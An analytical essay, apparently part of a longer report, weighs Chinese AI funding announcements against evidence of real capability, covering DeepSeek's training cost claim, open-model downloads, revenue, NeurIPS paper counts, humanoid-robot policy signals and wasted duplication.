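DeepSeek said that the final training run of the model underlying R1 cost about $5.6 million, and many people repeated this as the model's total cost. The figure deserves the same scepticism as the announced size of a Chinese city's fund, because by DeepSeek's own account it excluded earlier research and failed experiments and assumed the chips were rented by the hour. The true cost was many times higher, though probably still well below what American competitors were spending.

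Chinese companies have kept releasing strong models. Everlyn and colleagues describe Z.ai's GLM 5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 as the latest in a run of striking models that anyone can download, and consider ByteDance's Seedance the best video generator in the world. By that judgment, a Chinese company leads in at least one type of AI, the kind of difference that Ding thought a single national score would hide. The food delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Cunningham examines this and several similar claims in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*.

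A company a few months behind the leaders can produce a nearly equal model with much less computing because it knows which approaches worked and doesn't have to pay for the ones that failed. Recorded Future reports evidence that Chinese companies have also trained models on the outputs of foreign ones, against the owners' terms. To that extent, American spending helped pay for Chinese capability, which national totals cannot reflect.

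Money and chips matter more once a model has to serve customers, because every answer uses computing power. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10 percent of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI. Low prices are part of the reason. Wang says competition among Chinese developers cut the price of using their models by more than 90 percent. China does much better by use than by revenue. In early 2026, its downloadable models made up about 41 percent of downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models.

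Talent is harder to compare. Recorded Future counted papers accepted from 2021 to 2024 at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and found two Chinese universities at the top:

| Chinese institution | Type | Accepted papers | World rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsinghua University | University | 643 | 1 |
| Peking University | University | 458 | 2 |
| Huawei | Company | 228 | 6 |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Government institute | 141 | 11 |
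| China Telecom | State-owned company | 2 | Not ranked |

It nevertheless judged that the United States probably still led in talent, though by a shrinking margin, because of its universities and ability to attract foreign researchers. Paper counts favor large institutions. Researchers also move, so someone who trains at Tsinghua may work in California ten years later.

The ranking does provide some evidence about public money. Tsinghua and Peking are public universities, which rely on core funding and research grants that rarely make headlines. State-owned companies, which supply much of the capital in the headline funds, have other purposes and publish very little. University budgets are therefore a better starting point than the headline funds for an analyst looking for the public money behind China's research strength.

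### Announcements as a sign of priority

There is still a good case for taking announcements seriously. In China, local governments copy each new priority the central government announces, and Wang describes how private investors then move their money into the favoured field and founders start companies in it.

Humanoid robots are a recent example. In November 2023, guidelines from China's industry ministry called them a potentially disruptive technology, and local governments followed with plans and funds. Chinese start-ups in robotics and other AI with a physical body raised about 50 billion yuan in 610 funding rounds in the first nine months of 2025. More than 150 manufacturers had entered the market within two years of the guidelines. The ministry's document set this off, but it was a policy statement, not a fund, so there was no large sum to quote.

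Beraja and colleagues found that private investors followed the government's choice of company more than its cash. If government funding works mainly as a signal, an analyst can learn a lot from what a government announces but little from the amount. Someone who read China's 2017 AI plan and expected a serious national effort was right, whether or not they believed Tianjin's 100 billion yuan figure.

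The same signal also produces waste. China had at least 130 large language models by mid-2023, many of them nearly identical, and Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, called the contest a significant waste of resources. About 80,000 Chinese AI companies have closed in the past two years. Wang argues that the system is poor at earning returns but remarkably good at building an industry, citing electric vehicles, where about 400 of 500 new ventures failed and the survivors became formidable exporters. It is unclear whether AI will follow the same path, because AI companies, unlike car companies, depend on chips that a foreign government can withhold.

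Announcing a priority also takes little effort, so what a government gives up for it is better evidence of its intentions. Local governments that pay half of a data centre's power bill only if it uses Chinese chips are accepting slower computers in exchange for independence from American suppliers. Three rounds of the chip fund over ten years, each larger than the last, are stronger evidence of Beijing's intentions than any single launch.

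Large government funding figures often point to a gap in capability, because governments tend to spend most on what they lack. China has put $98 billion into its chip fund because it can't make or buy the chips it wants. The US government didn't need a comparable fund for AI data centres because Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were already building them.
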